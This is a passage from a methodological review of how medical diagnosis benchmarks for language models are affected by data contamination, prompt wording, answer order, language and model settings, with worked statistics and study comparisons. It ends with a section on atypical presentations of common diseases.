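Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases. The result is 6.3 ± 16.6 percentage points, or roughly −10 to +23, so o1-preview's accuracy on new cases might be anywhere from 10 points higher to 23 points lower than on older ones.

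Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 34 newer cases. With groups of these sizes, the test would detect a true drop four times out of five only if the drop were about 25 points. Detecting a 6.3-point drop that reliably would take about 700 cases in each group, and the journal publishes around 40 suitable cases a year.

If the dates are right, o1-preview can't have memorised the newer cases, and it still found 25 of the 34 diagnoses (74%, with a 95% interval of about 57% to 85%). Memorisation therefore can't be the main reason for its high score on CPCs, but it could have added several points, enough to affect a close comparison with another model.

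SDBench, Microsoft's interactive version of the CPCs, has a similar check. Its 304 cases date from 2017 to 2025, and Nori and colleagues held back the 56 newest, from 2024 and 2025, until they had finalised their methods. They did this to detect memorisation and to check that they hadn't tuned their system, MAI-DxO, to the cases they developed it on. The AI systems tended to do better on the 56 newest cases than on the full set, and Nori and colleagues conclude that memorisation did not drive their results.

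A figure caption describes the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but the main text says only that most of them came out after the models' cutoffs. The sample is also small. For a system with 80% accuracy, a comparison between the 56 newer cases and the other 248 has a margin of error of about ±12 percentage points.

Better scores on new cases don't rule out memorisation either, because the new cases may be easier. If they were ten points easier, a model that gained five points on the older cases from memorisation would still score five points higher on the new ones. Physicians' scores on both groups would show whether the difficulty had changed, but the physicians in this study worked only on the 56 newest cases.

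### Does a drop show contamination?

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, did find a drop. Every week they collect new cases from four online medical communities where verified doctors answer questions. The paper reports 2,756 cases, all posted since January 2023. They scored the advice of 38 models against checklists made from the doctors' replies, so the benchmark measures the quality of advice rather than of differentials.

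Thirty-two of the 38 models scored lower on cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set. The largest drop was about four points, for Kimi-K2. Because the full set includes the new cases, this comparison understates the gap between old and new. If f is the share of cases that are new, then

full-set score − new-case score = (1 − f) × (old-case score − new-case score)

If half the cases were new, a drop of four points would mean a gap of eight between old and new.

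Yan and colleagues say that the drops confirm "pervasive data contamination risks". The argument from a drop to contamination goes like this:

1. The model does worse on cases from after its cutoff.
2. It could have seen the earlier cases in training, but not the later ones.
3. Nothing else that affects its score differs between the two groups.
4. So part of its score on the earlier cases comes from memory.

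The third step is doubtful, because the later cases may be harder. The models all answered questions from the same pool, so one batch of difficult recent cases could lower most of their scores. Thirty-two out of 38 is therefore weaker evidence than 32 heads in 38 independent coin tosses would be. Yan and colleagues also report that average scores were lower on cases posted after January 2025. Harder cases would explain a decline at a particular calendar date just as well as contamination would.

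Comparing models with different training cutoffs could separate the effect of memory from that of case difficulty. If one model's training data ends in January 2024 and another's in January 2025, only the second could have seen cases published in mid-2024. If those cases are just harder, both models should do worse on them. If memory matters, the second model's lead over the first should be larger on those cases than on cases neither model could have seen.

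Outdated knowledge is another possible cause. A model whose training ended in 2024 can't know about a guideline from 2025, and it would give worse advice on new cases even if it had never seen any of the old ones. Yan and colleagues tested this on cases from January 2026 by giving six models relevant medical reference material. Four of the six show the range of results:

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with reference material |
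|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2% | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5% | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5% | 8.7% | 15.5% |

With reference material, Qwen3-14B recovered all of its drop in score, GLM-4.5 about two-thirds, and GPT-5.2 only about a seventh. A guideline can't restore a model's memory of a forum thread, so the recovered part seems to reflect missing knowledge more than a lack of memorized text. However, the experiment didn't test reference material on the older cases. If such material raises scores on all cases, the recovery overstates how much of the drop was due to outdated knowledge.

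This problem is probably smaller for differential diagnosis than for advice, because the signs of most diseases change more slowly than recommended treatments. New diseases are an exception.

### When rewriting removes the drop

The wording of the questions also matters. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) started with 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints posted between May 2023 and June 2025. They had a language model write 1,643 difficult questions based on theorems in the papers, then tested eight models with various cutoffs on them. The models did about 2 points better on average on questions from papers posted after their cutoffs. Such preprints are common in training data, so this result suggests that contamination does not always cause a drop in scores after the cutoff.

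Zhang and colleagues then blanked out key terms in abstracts from the same collection and asked models to fill them in. This time most scores fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 points for o4-mini, 1.5 for Llama 4 Scout and 2.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In a similar test on abstracts from an earlier benchmark, the scores of three other models fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points.

They found the same effect in programming. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their training cutoffs. This drop was no longer clear after a language model reworded the problems without changing their solutions. Rewording reduced the drop less on multiple-choice questions about news events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, perhaps because rewording can't supply knowledge of an event that happened after training.

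These results make the before-and-after check harder to interpret. A drop that disappears after rewording probably came from memory of the original text, since harder material or outdated knowledge would still lower scores. But the lack of a drop on reworded questions doesn't show that a model never saw the source. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training data. They chose 40 papers from that data and used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. The method ranked the source paper as the most influential document 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for questions that a language model had written from the same papers.

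LiveMedBench also rewords its cases, using language models to break each forum thread into separate facts and write these up as a new narrative. That should make the exact wording harder to recall, yet the scores still fell. Contamination is therefore a less likely explanation for the drop than Yan and colleagues suggest, although a model might still remember the gist of a thread. In SDBench, the diagnostician starts with a two- or three-sentence abstract and gets everything else in another model's words, so the lack of a drop there is weaker evidence against contamination than it appears.

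A better experiment would give a model both old and new CPCs, each in its original wording and in a reworded version. If the model remembers the published text, rewording should lower its score on the old cases but not on the new ones. Harder cases and outdated knowledge would affect both versions of a case about equally, so they would have little effect on the difference between the two scores. The experiment would still not detect memory of a case's gist, which rewording preserves.

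### When did a case become public?

All of these comparisons depend on getting the dates right. A journal may give a case report a 2025 issue date although the text has been online since the previous autumn, or longer as a preprint.

To avoid contamination, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, looked for dermatology reports that had first appeared in 2025 or later, after the training cutoffs of all five models in their study. They found 1,372 with a suitable publication year. For each one they collected the dates of online publication, print publication, PubMed listing and any preprint. They searched for preprints through publishers' links and by looking for nearly identical titles. They then used the earliest date on which anyone could have read the report, ignoring the dates of submission and acceptance. This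 removed 96 reports (7.0%).

An error of that size wouldn't distort a score much. If a model's true accuracy is 75% and 7% of the supposedly new cases are old ones it has memorized perfectly, it would score just under 77%. But the correction takes little work, and the share of misdated cases could be higher in fields where more authors post preprints.

The researchers also used a language model to turn the reports into questions, and a second check removed 457 of the 1,538 candidates because their text revealed the answer. A model can answer such questions correctly without having seen the report or knowing any dermatology, so restricting the reports by date does not prevent this kind of leak.

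Their system, CORA, looks up medical texts before it answers, and it helped more on the new cases than on public exam questions. With Gemma 3 as the underlying model, it raised accuracy by 22.7 and 8.6 percentage points respectively. Gemma 3 had more room to improve on the new cases, where it scored 37.5% without help, compared with 76.9% on the public questions, and CORA removed just over a third of its errors on each set. The larger gain on the new cases is therefore weak evidence that Gemma 3 had memorised the public questions and so had less need to look things up. The public questions were also multiple-choice, while the new ones required a written answer, so Chanda and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy across the two sets.

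### Asking the model to continue the text

A more direct check for verbatim memory is to show a model the first half of a document and ask for the rest. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *EarlyDx* (2026) for a benchmark of emergency patients based on MIMIC-IV, a hospital database widely shared among researchers. They cut 200 radiology reports halfway through the findings and asked three models to continue each one. Then they looked for runs of identical tokens in the model's continuation and the real one.

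Radiologists use many stock phrases, so some overlap is inevitable. Li and colleagues therefore also compared each continuation with a randomly chosen report. Only overlap above this baseline suggests that the model had memorized the original.

| Model | Average longest match, real text | Average longest match, random report | Exact ten-token matches, real text | Exact ten-token matches, random report |
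|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-550B | 2.9 tokens | 1.6 tokens | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.2 tokens | 1.3 tokens | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.2 tokens | 1.7 tokens | 3.2% | 0% |

The longest match was twelve tokens, which could still be a stock phrase. Li and colleagues describe the samples for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as small, and conclude that the results don't establish memorisation but also can't rule out prior exposure for those two models.

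A random report is also a rather weak control. The first half of a report on a broken hip makes some phrases in the second half much more likely, and a random report may be about lung disease. Part of the excess overlap could therefore come from ordinary prediction rather than memorization. Comparing each continuation with another report on the same kind of injury would be a stricter test.

The check can also miss memorization of the diagnosis, which is the kind that matters most. A model might have memorized that the patient in a certain CPC turned out to have *Erysipelothrix* without being able to reproduce a line of the case. Conversely, a model could reproduce a radiology report from EarlyDx without having been trained on the correct diagnosis, because EarlyDx takes its correct diagnoses from a separate table in the database.

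Li and colleagues give two reasons why they think contamination had little effect on their results. The first is that Nemotron-550B, which showed no sign of memorisation, was not the weakest system they tested. This isn't very convincing, because on their main measure it scored lowest of the four large general-purpose models, and only a small medical model did worse. The second reason, which is better, is that the general-purpose models found at most 31% of the diagnoses that the record supported but did not state outright. A model that had memorised the answers should have found many more.

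### Private and newly written cases

Cases that have never been public avoid the problem of dates. On six unreleased vignettes from Berner's set, Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 92% for GPT-4 and 97% for o1-preview, so both models can do well on cases they are very unlikely to have read. But these scores are based on points for diagnostic reasoning on only six cases, so comparing them with the 78.3% on CPCs can't show how much memory contributed to the CPC result.

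Private cases may not stay private, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the case to the company that runs it. Other researchers also can't easily check private cases or their answer key, a point Al-Lawati and colleagues make about private benchmarks in general. They add that constantly replacing the questions, as LiveMedBench does, takes a lot of work and makes it hard to compare models over time.

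Researchers can also ask clinicians to write new cases, which a model can't have memorised unless the writer borrowed heavily from a published case. It is hard, though, to find published cases of similar difficulty to compare them with. The new cases may be tidier and more typical than published puzzles, which would raise scores and hide the effect of memorisation. They may also be harder, in which case the lower scores would look like evidence of contamination.

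Direct comparisons of models' performance on published and unpublished diagnostic cases seem to be rare. Takahashi, von Liechti and Tarshizi (2025), in *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?*, cite one in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished vignettes than on published internal medicine cases. They suggest that models' success with vignettes may come from recalling facts rather than from reasoning. They give no figures and don't discuss whether the two sets were equally difficult, so their account only weakly supports that view.

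An experiment in mathematics is a better template for such a study. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe how researchers made a private counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy was up to 13% lower on the private set in some families of models. A medical version could pair each published case with an unpublished patient who had the same disease. Doctors who knew neither case could then attempt both to show whether the two sets were equally hard.

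### Contaminating a model on purpose

None of these checks shows what contamination would look like. To find out, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026, *First, do NOHARM*) deliberately contaminated two models. Their benchmark, which tests advice on managing patients, is based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. In June 2026 they released 30% of it and kept the rest private.

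They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the public cases and the experts' recommendations in its instructions. They also trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model from Google, on the public cases four times. When tested, both models were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern.

Controls like these show that a test can detect contamination, which the other studies mostly assume. But these two are extreme examples. A model trained on a single summary of a case would have a much smaller advantage, and this experiment doesn't show whether the test would detect it. Training copies of a model on a case once, several times, or only in paraphrase would show how much contamination the test can miss.

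Wu and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on the public and private cases. A correlation reflects whether the models keep their relative positions, so it wouldn't change if every model scored five points too high on the public cases. Because the researchers ran most of their automated tests in May and June 2026, the models could hardly have trained on cases released in mid-June. The comparison will become more informative as newer models appear.

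### Looking up the answer

Testing a model on cases published after its training cutoff doesn't prevent contamination if the model can search the web. It can find a case from last week as easily as one from 2021, so its scores on cases from before and after the cutoff might be equally inflated. The simplest precaution is to turn search off, as Rao and colleagues did. Nori and colleagues likewise barred their physicians from searching, because the CPCs are online.

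Researchers who test a model through a company's service have to trust that it isn't looking things up without their knowledge. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by including models with downloadable weights, run by other companies, and found consistent trends across both kinds of model.

Turning search off isn't workable for tools that depend on it. CORA relies on a library of case reports, so Chanda and colleagues limited the library to reports published up to 2024 and tested CORA on reports from 2025 onwards. It could look up similar patients but not the patient in the test case. The commercial clinical tools that Wu and colleagues tested base their answers on medical articles and guidelines, and outsiders can't restrict what these tools search in the same way. Private cases are the safest test for such products, and Wu and colleagues asked the companies not to retain the cases sent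 to them.

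## Sensitivity to wording, format, language and model settings

A model's diagnoses can be sensitive to the wording of a prompt even when the model has never seen the case before. For the woman with chest pain, a swollen calf and a recent long flight, a researcher could replace "pain that sharpens when she breathes in" with "pleuritic pain", mention the flight first, add that the weather is sunny, or translate the notes into Polish. None of these changes should alter the model's list of diagnoses, but a scan showing no clots in her lung arteries should. Stability alone is little evidence of diagnostic ability, since a model that diagnosed everybody with pulmonary embolism would be perfectly stable.

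Some changes are hard to classify as irrelevant because they carry diagnostic information. Notes in Polish hint that the patient lives in Poland, which makes some infections more likely. Quizzes favour unusual diseases, so a model that changes its answer when told that a case is a quiz may be reasoning correctly. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, tested the effect of that hint on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 150 radiology quiz cases. They reasoned that human doctors adjust to a quiz, consciously or not.

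A model may also give different answers to the same question. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses*, the small model Llama 3.1 8B refused to diagnose one rare disease, then diagnosed it when the researchers asked again with the same settings.

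### Flip rates and their baseline

The flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes between two versions of the question. Suppose a model diagnoses 100 patients from one wording of their notes and then from another:

| First wording | Second wording | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | Same wrong diagnosis | 12 |
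| Wrong | Different wrong diagnosis | 8 |

Accuracy is 65% both times, but 38 patients get a different diagnosis the second time. With accuracy at 65% both times, the share of patients whose diagnosis changes could be anywhere from 0 to 70%.

Researchers have to decide whether a flip in a ranked list means a new condition in first place, the reference diagnosis dropping off the list, or any change at all. Lists of ten will nearly always differ somewhere, so flip rates based on different definitions aren't comparable.

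A flip rate also needs a baseline, which comes from running identical text more than once. Suppose that for one patient a model puts pulmonary embolism first in 80% of runs and pneumonia first in 20%. The chance that two runs on the same text disagree is

1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32

A flip rate of 32% after rewording would therefore not be evidence that the wording mattered. If the rewording shifts the split to 60% and 40%, one run of each version will disagree with probability 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.44, and only the 12 percentage points above 32% come from the wording.

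Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, but this isn't always possible. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues (2026) could not adjust it for GPT-5, and Llama 3.3 did not reliably give coherent answers below 0.3. They therefore ran both models twice on their 30 cases in English and Polish. Llama 3.3 averaged 17.0 and 17.3 points out of 24 in English, and 12.0 and 11.5 in Polish, so the gap between languages was about ten times the difference between runs. Repeating the runs is a useful check on the averages, but calculating a flip rate would require comparing the two runs case by case.

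### The order of the options

The highest recent flip rate comes from *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tested Google's MedGemma 4B on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with the temperature at zero. Rearranging the four answer options in four different ways changed 59.1% of the model's answers on average. One rearrangement, which moved only the wrong options, changed 36.1% of the answers but left accuracy at 47.6%.

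Other results in the same paper cast doubt on these figures. Moving every option along by one place reduced accuracy to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. But in a separate test of 1,000 questions, each in four orders, average accuracy was 45.1% and varied by only about 2 points between orders. For that test, the researchers matched each letter back to the option it stood for. If they did not do so in the main experiment, a model that chose the same disease in its new position would count as having flipped. That would also explain why accuracy didn't change when the right answer kept its letter. Their code is public, so somebody could check how the main experiment matched letters to options.

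MedGemma 4B seems to be sensitive to the order of answer options, because its answers to the four versions agreed only 70% of the time on average. But it is one small model, and open questions from patients or doctors have no options to reorder.

### The order of the findings, and extra text

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built the MedEVM benchmark from 1,050 published case reports. A model receives ten candidate diagnoses, then the findings one at a time, about 26 per case. After each finding, it either waits or gives a final diagnosis. The researchers used other models to mark the point in each case where the findings first rule out all but one candidate.

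Shuffling the findings that came before this point changed the outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of cases, depending on the model. The outcome counted as changed if the model named a different disease or answered in only one of the two runs. The nine models ranged from Qwen3-8B to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6.

Much of this effect arises because a model that commits to a diagnosis early has seen only some of the findings, and shuffling changes which ones. A fairer comparison includes only cases in which the model had received the same findings in both orders before committing. For the seven models with at least 350 such cases, outcomes differed between the two orders 13% to 21% of the time. Some of the shuffled orders also mixed findings from different stages of the work-up in a way that no doctor would.

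Feng and colleagues also inserted text that added no new information, and measured how often the outcome changed:

| Model | Repeated finding | Irrelevant text | Paraphrased finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.7% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.3% | 13.3% | 11.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.6% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.7% | 27.0% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 31.5% |

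The rates vary widely between models but hardly at all between kinds of text. A remark about the weather had about the same effect as a restated symptom, so the content of the insertion probably didn't matter much. The flips may come from having an extra turn in the conversation, or from random variation that would have occurred anyway. The researchers compared each altered run with only one original run. Without a second original run to show how often the answer changes by chance, these figures can't distinguish these two explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 also never committed to a diagnosis in about 60% of cases, so many of its flips may have been between answering and not answering.

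Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, reordered the sentences in artificial notes about children with suspected appendicitis. Models that diagnosed directly from the notes became markedly less accurate. The researchers had generated the notes from hospital data with a template and a language model, and the only diagnostic question was whether the child had appendicitis.

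### Rewording

There is less evidence on changes of wording alone. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) tested five models on 100 exam questions after changing either the medical terms or the sentence structure. GPT-3.5's share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when terms were changed and to 94.2% when structure was changed. The five-point drop for structure is modest, and a valid response isn't necessarily a correct diagnosis, so this result only weakly supports Alkaeed's conclusion that models often break down when sentences are restructured.

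Other scores in the study measure how closely a response resembles a reference text. Alkaeed concedes that these can miss a negation, which in medicine may reverse the meaning. At least one rewording also changed the meaning of the original, replacing "auscultation" (listening to the body) with "stethoscope". GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and two of the other models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, are an older type not designed to write answers. The study is therefore weak evidence of how current models respond to a paraphrase.

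*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* covers newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, on images of skin conditions. Over 5,248 evaluations, stating the patient's skin type made no significant difference to accuracy, even when the stated type was badly wrong. Individual diagnoses could still have changed, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, without much effect on average accuracy.

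### Language

Translating a vignette changes nearly every word but keeps the clinical facts the same. Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 vignettes in French and translated them into English for *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*. Two physicians scored five models' answers on an 18-point scale. Four models scored higher in English: DeepSeek-R1 by 0.37 points, GPT-4-Turbo by 0.49, BioMistral-7B by 0.78 and Llama 3.1 405B by 0.91. OpenAI's o3 showed no overall gap, but its median score was 18 in both languages, so the test was too easy to reveal a small difference.

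Accuracy on the final diagnosis differed significantly between English and French only for Llama. The differentials worsened more in French, with GPT-4-Turbo earning the point for a suitable differential in 78% of ratings in English and 65% in French. However, the two physicians barely agreed on when to award this point (kappa 0.12).

Each model answered each vignette once per language. This is enough to estimate an average gap between languages, because random variation tends to cancel out over 180 cases, but not to determine whether the language changed any particular patient's diagnosis.

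The gaps in the English–Polish study were larger. Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur and colleagues used 30 vignettes based on real patients and asked each model for three diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the tests needed to confirm it.

| Model | Advantage in English (out of 24 points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.73 | 4.69 to 8.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.97 | 2.92 to 7.01 |
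| Meditron3 70B | 4.57 | 2.52 to 6.61 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 2.78 | 0.74 to 4.83 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.35 | −1.70 to 2.40 |
| GPT-5 | −0.02 | −2.06 to 2.03 |

The test used only 30 cases, so GPT-5 could still be about 2 points better in either language. Bielik, a Polish model, showed no clear gap but scored only about 11 points in both languages. As in the French study, the change of language lowered scores for the final diagnosis less than for the rest of the answer. Qwen2.5 averaged 2.3 plausible diagnoses out of three in English and 1.5 in Polish, but no model's accuracy on the final diagnosis differed significantly between the languages.

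A much larger study found that language had little effect. Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o and Meditron3 70B 4,917 rare-disease cases in ten languages. GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 19.9% of cases in English and in 16.9% to 20.6% in the other nine languages. Meditron3 ranked it first less often in Polish than in English, by over 4 percentage points, but included it in the top ten less often in English than in any other language.

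These results are compatible, because Chimirri and colleagues checked only whether the list named the disease. Language seems to affect a model's reasoning and the range of alternatives it lists more than its ability to name the disease. The cases in Chimirri and colleagues' study were also unusually uniform, because a program assembled them from standard terms that experts had translated.

A result for one language may not apply to another. In the rare-disease diagnosis comparison that included Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 did about equally well in Chinese and English, but its 72B version had the largest gap in Polish.

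### Choosing the best prompt, or imposing a bad one

Researchers can make a model look better than it is by trying many prompts and reporting the best. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tries each on 100 cases. Each score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would average about 67%. In practice researchers test all the prompts on the same cases, so the inflation is smaller, but part of the best prompt's lead is still due to luck.

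The choice of prompt matters most when the model and clinicians have similar scores. In *Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis*, the best prompt put the correct diagnosis in the top three in 82% of cases, compared with 76% for human experts, but the experts' first choice was correct more often (61% compared with 55%). If the researchers picked that prompt after seeing the results, the model's score is the best of several attempts, while the experts had only one.

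The opposite error is to judge a model by a format that no user would impose. MedEVM requires models to answer in a fixed machine-readable format without explanation. Under these rules, Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 37.5% of a 200-case subset, the lowest score of five models. Feng and colleagues then shortened the record of the model's earlier decisions and changed the response format and the way their software processed the answers. Its accuracy rose to 75.0%, the highest of the five, although it received the same findings and no extra medical knowledge. The other four models did slightly worse with these changes, so neither setup was best for all five.

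Sadanandan and Behzadan may have made a similar mistake when they asked MedGemma 4B to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 47.6% to 41.9%, and they conclude that such reasoning backfires. But they cut off every response at 256 tokens, and their scoring program took the first valid letter as the answer. One response begins with option A, tuberculosis, and a comment that it is rare in children. It breaks off before any conclusion, and the program records A. The program may therefore have misread some of the responses that were counted as reasoning errors.

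Testing a model with a strict output format is fair if the finished product will use that format. A hospital system that needs a code in a database field should be tested that way, but the score then applies to that system, not to the answers a doctor would get in a chat.

### Settings, versions and dates

Reasoning effort can change a score as much as the choice of model. When reasoning was switched on in MedEVM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash committed to a diagnosis before it had enough evidence in 97.3% of cases, up from 24.6%, and its accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. This shows that the model stopped too soon, but it doesn't show that reasoning would harm its diagnosis of a complete case. Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning off, so their scores apply only to that setting. A description of an evaluation should include the reasoning setting and whether the model had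 search access.

Companies update models without renaming them, so a product name alone doesn't identify the model tested. Chimirri and colleagues give the exact version of GPT-4o they used, from August 2024, and the period in which they queried it, so another team can at least tell whether it is testing the same model.

Readers also need the test date because publication takes a long time. Bazoge and colleagues queried GPT-4-Turbo on 6 August 2024 and published 21 months later, in May 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, Rao and colleagues ran their tests from January to December 2025 and published in April 2026. Even a recent test can involve old models. The models in the English–Polish study were chosen in January 2026, but they included Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, which both came out in 2024.

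An old result still holds for the model version tested, but only a new test can show whether later versions share the weakness. Newer models are not always more consistent. GPT-5 showed no overall gap between English and Polish, while Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, had some of the highest flip rates in MedEVM.

### A workable protocol

A research team could deal with most of these problems as follows:

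1. Choose the prompt on separate cases, as Kanjee and colleagues did for GPT-4, and then leave it alone.
2. Write several paraphrases of each test case, some with the findings in a different but natural order. Have a clinician confirm that the facts are unchanged.
3. Run every version several times, each in a new chat, with the format and settings that users will have.
4. Record the exact model version, the dates, the temperature, the reasoning setting, search access and any limit on length.
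5. Report the average accuracy, the range across wordings, and the flip rates both within and between wordings.

If a model answers 100 cases, each worded five ways and run four times per wording, it gives 2,000 answers. For each case, 30 pairs of answers come from identical text and 160 from different wordings. If 12% of the identical-text pairs disagree and 15% of the different-wording pairs do, rewording adds only three percentage points to the disagreement already present between repeated runs. If 30% of the different-wording pairs disagree instead, wording is a serious problem, even if average accuracy is high.

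Chimirri and colleagues paid about $154 for roughly 49,000 GPT-4o responses. Physicians' time costs far more, but checking whether two answers differ doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis. A program can group the answers that name the same disease, so physicians need to mark each distinct diagnosis only once.

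## Atypical presentations of common diseases

Two patients with the same disease can differ in their symptoms as well as in how their notes are worded. Suppose that a 78-year-old woman with diabetes is having a heart attack. She comes to an emergency department feeling sick, sweaty and short of breath, but when a nurse asks about chest pain, she says she has none.

### What counts as atypical

A disease presents atypically when it appears without its usual features or with unusual ones. Chest pain is the most common symptom of a heart attack in both sexes, according to the *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026), a joint document from European and American cardiology societies. Heart attacks without chest pain are more common in older people and people with diabetes. Patients without chest pain are more often diagnosed late and are more likely to die in hospital.

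How often common diseases present atypically depends on the definition of "atypical". In the registry behind *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction*, almost 40% of 3,501 heart attack patients lacked typical chest pain, but only 4.8% had no pain in the chest or upper abdomen. A benchmark drawn from the same hospitals would therefore include about eight times as many atypical heart attacks under the looser definition as under the stricter one.

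Harada, Kawamura and colleagues reviewed 56 papers in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (2025) and found that only 34 explained how they identified an atypical presentation. They propose describing each case by four kinds of features. Primary features are the textbook ones, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features, such as sudden fluid in the lungs, still bring the disease to mind. Uncommon features, such as throat discomfort, occur in only a few patients, and chameleon features normally point to a different disease. A study could label both a heart attack with fluid in the lungs and one with only throat discomfort as atypical, although the first is easier to recognise.

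Cardiology societies discourage the words "typical" and "atypical" because doctors apply "atypical" more often to women's symptoms, and the label may delay diagnosis. A test of a language model can avoid some of these problems by stating exactly which usual feature of the disease is missing.

Several other things can make a case hard:

| Kind of case | Example | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
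| Atypical presentation | A heart attack in a woman who has no chest pain | The usual sign is absent |
| Rare disease | An adrenal tumour that causes attacks of sweating and palpitations | Few doctors have seen one |
| Incomplete information | A heart attack with chest pain that nobody wrote down | The sign exists but the reader can't see it |
| Misleading detail | A heart attack in a man who strained his chest lifting boxes yesterday | A true fact suggests the wrong cause |

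Researchers can easily confuse atypical vignettes with incomplete ones. Deleting "chest pain" from a vignette only makes it incomplete. To make it atypical, they have to state that the patient has no chest pain.

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested how missing information affects diagnosis in simulated headache patients. Every patient met the official criteria for one of 33 conditions, but the simulated doctor asked between 20% and 100% of the standard questions. With full histories, GPT-5.2's list included the correct diagnosis 97.5% of the time. With a fifth of the information, accuracy was 50% or less for several dangerous conditions, including meningitis and bleeding around the brain. GPT-5.2 listed about 5.3 diagnoses on average in both cases, although a careful doctor who knew less would probably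 consider more possibilities. Auger and Scott describe atypical patients as part of their motivation, but their results show the effect of missing information rather than atypical symptoms.

### Why a rare disease can be easier

Wilson disease, a rare disorder in which copper builds up in the body, can leave brownish rings around the edge of the cornea. Suppose that 30 people in a million have such rings because of Wilson disease and five have them for other reasons. Anyone who diagnoses Wilson disease from the rings alone would then be right in 30 of 35 cases, or 86% of the time.

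Suppose 2,000 people in the same million have a heart attack in a given year, and 100 of them feel only nausea and exhaustion. Another 10,000 people have the same symptoms from a stomach infection or some other cause. The chance that a patient with these symptoms is having a heart attack is 100 in 10,100, or about 1%. Heart attacks are far more common than Wilson disease, but these symptoms do little to distinguish them from other causes.

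A model that has memorized a great many unusual signs has an advantage in the first case but little in the second. It may even be at a disadvantage in the second if its training texts mention chest pain in nearly every account of a heart attack.

However, models do not always perform well on rare diseases. In *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, the best of seven language models ranked the correct genetic disease first in 23.6% of 5,213 published cases. Exomiser, a conventional program for diagnosing such diseases, did so in 35.5%.

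### Collecting published cases

In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation*, Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues (2024) used 25 vignettes from a special issue of a Japanese journal. Each described a real patient with a common disease that doctors had at first misdiagnosed. In March 2024, the researchers gave the vignettes to ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in three cases (12%) and in its top five in eleven (44%). It ranked a 55-year-old woman's heart attack second, but left a 60-year-old man's torn aorta out of its top five.

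GPT-4 had put the correct diagnosis first in 39% of CPCs, which are some of the hardest diagnostic cases in medicine, so it did worse on these common diseases. However, the two studies also differed in language and format, and three successes out of 25 gives a very imprecise estimate.

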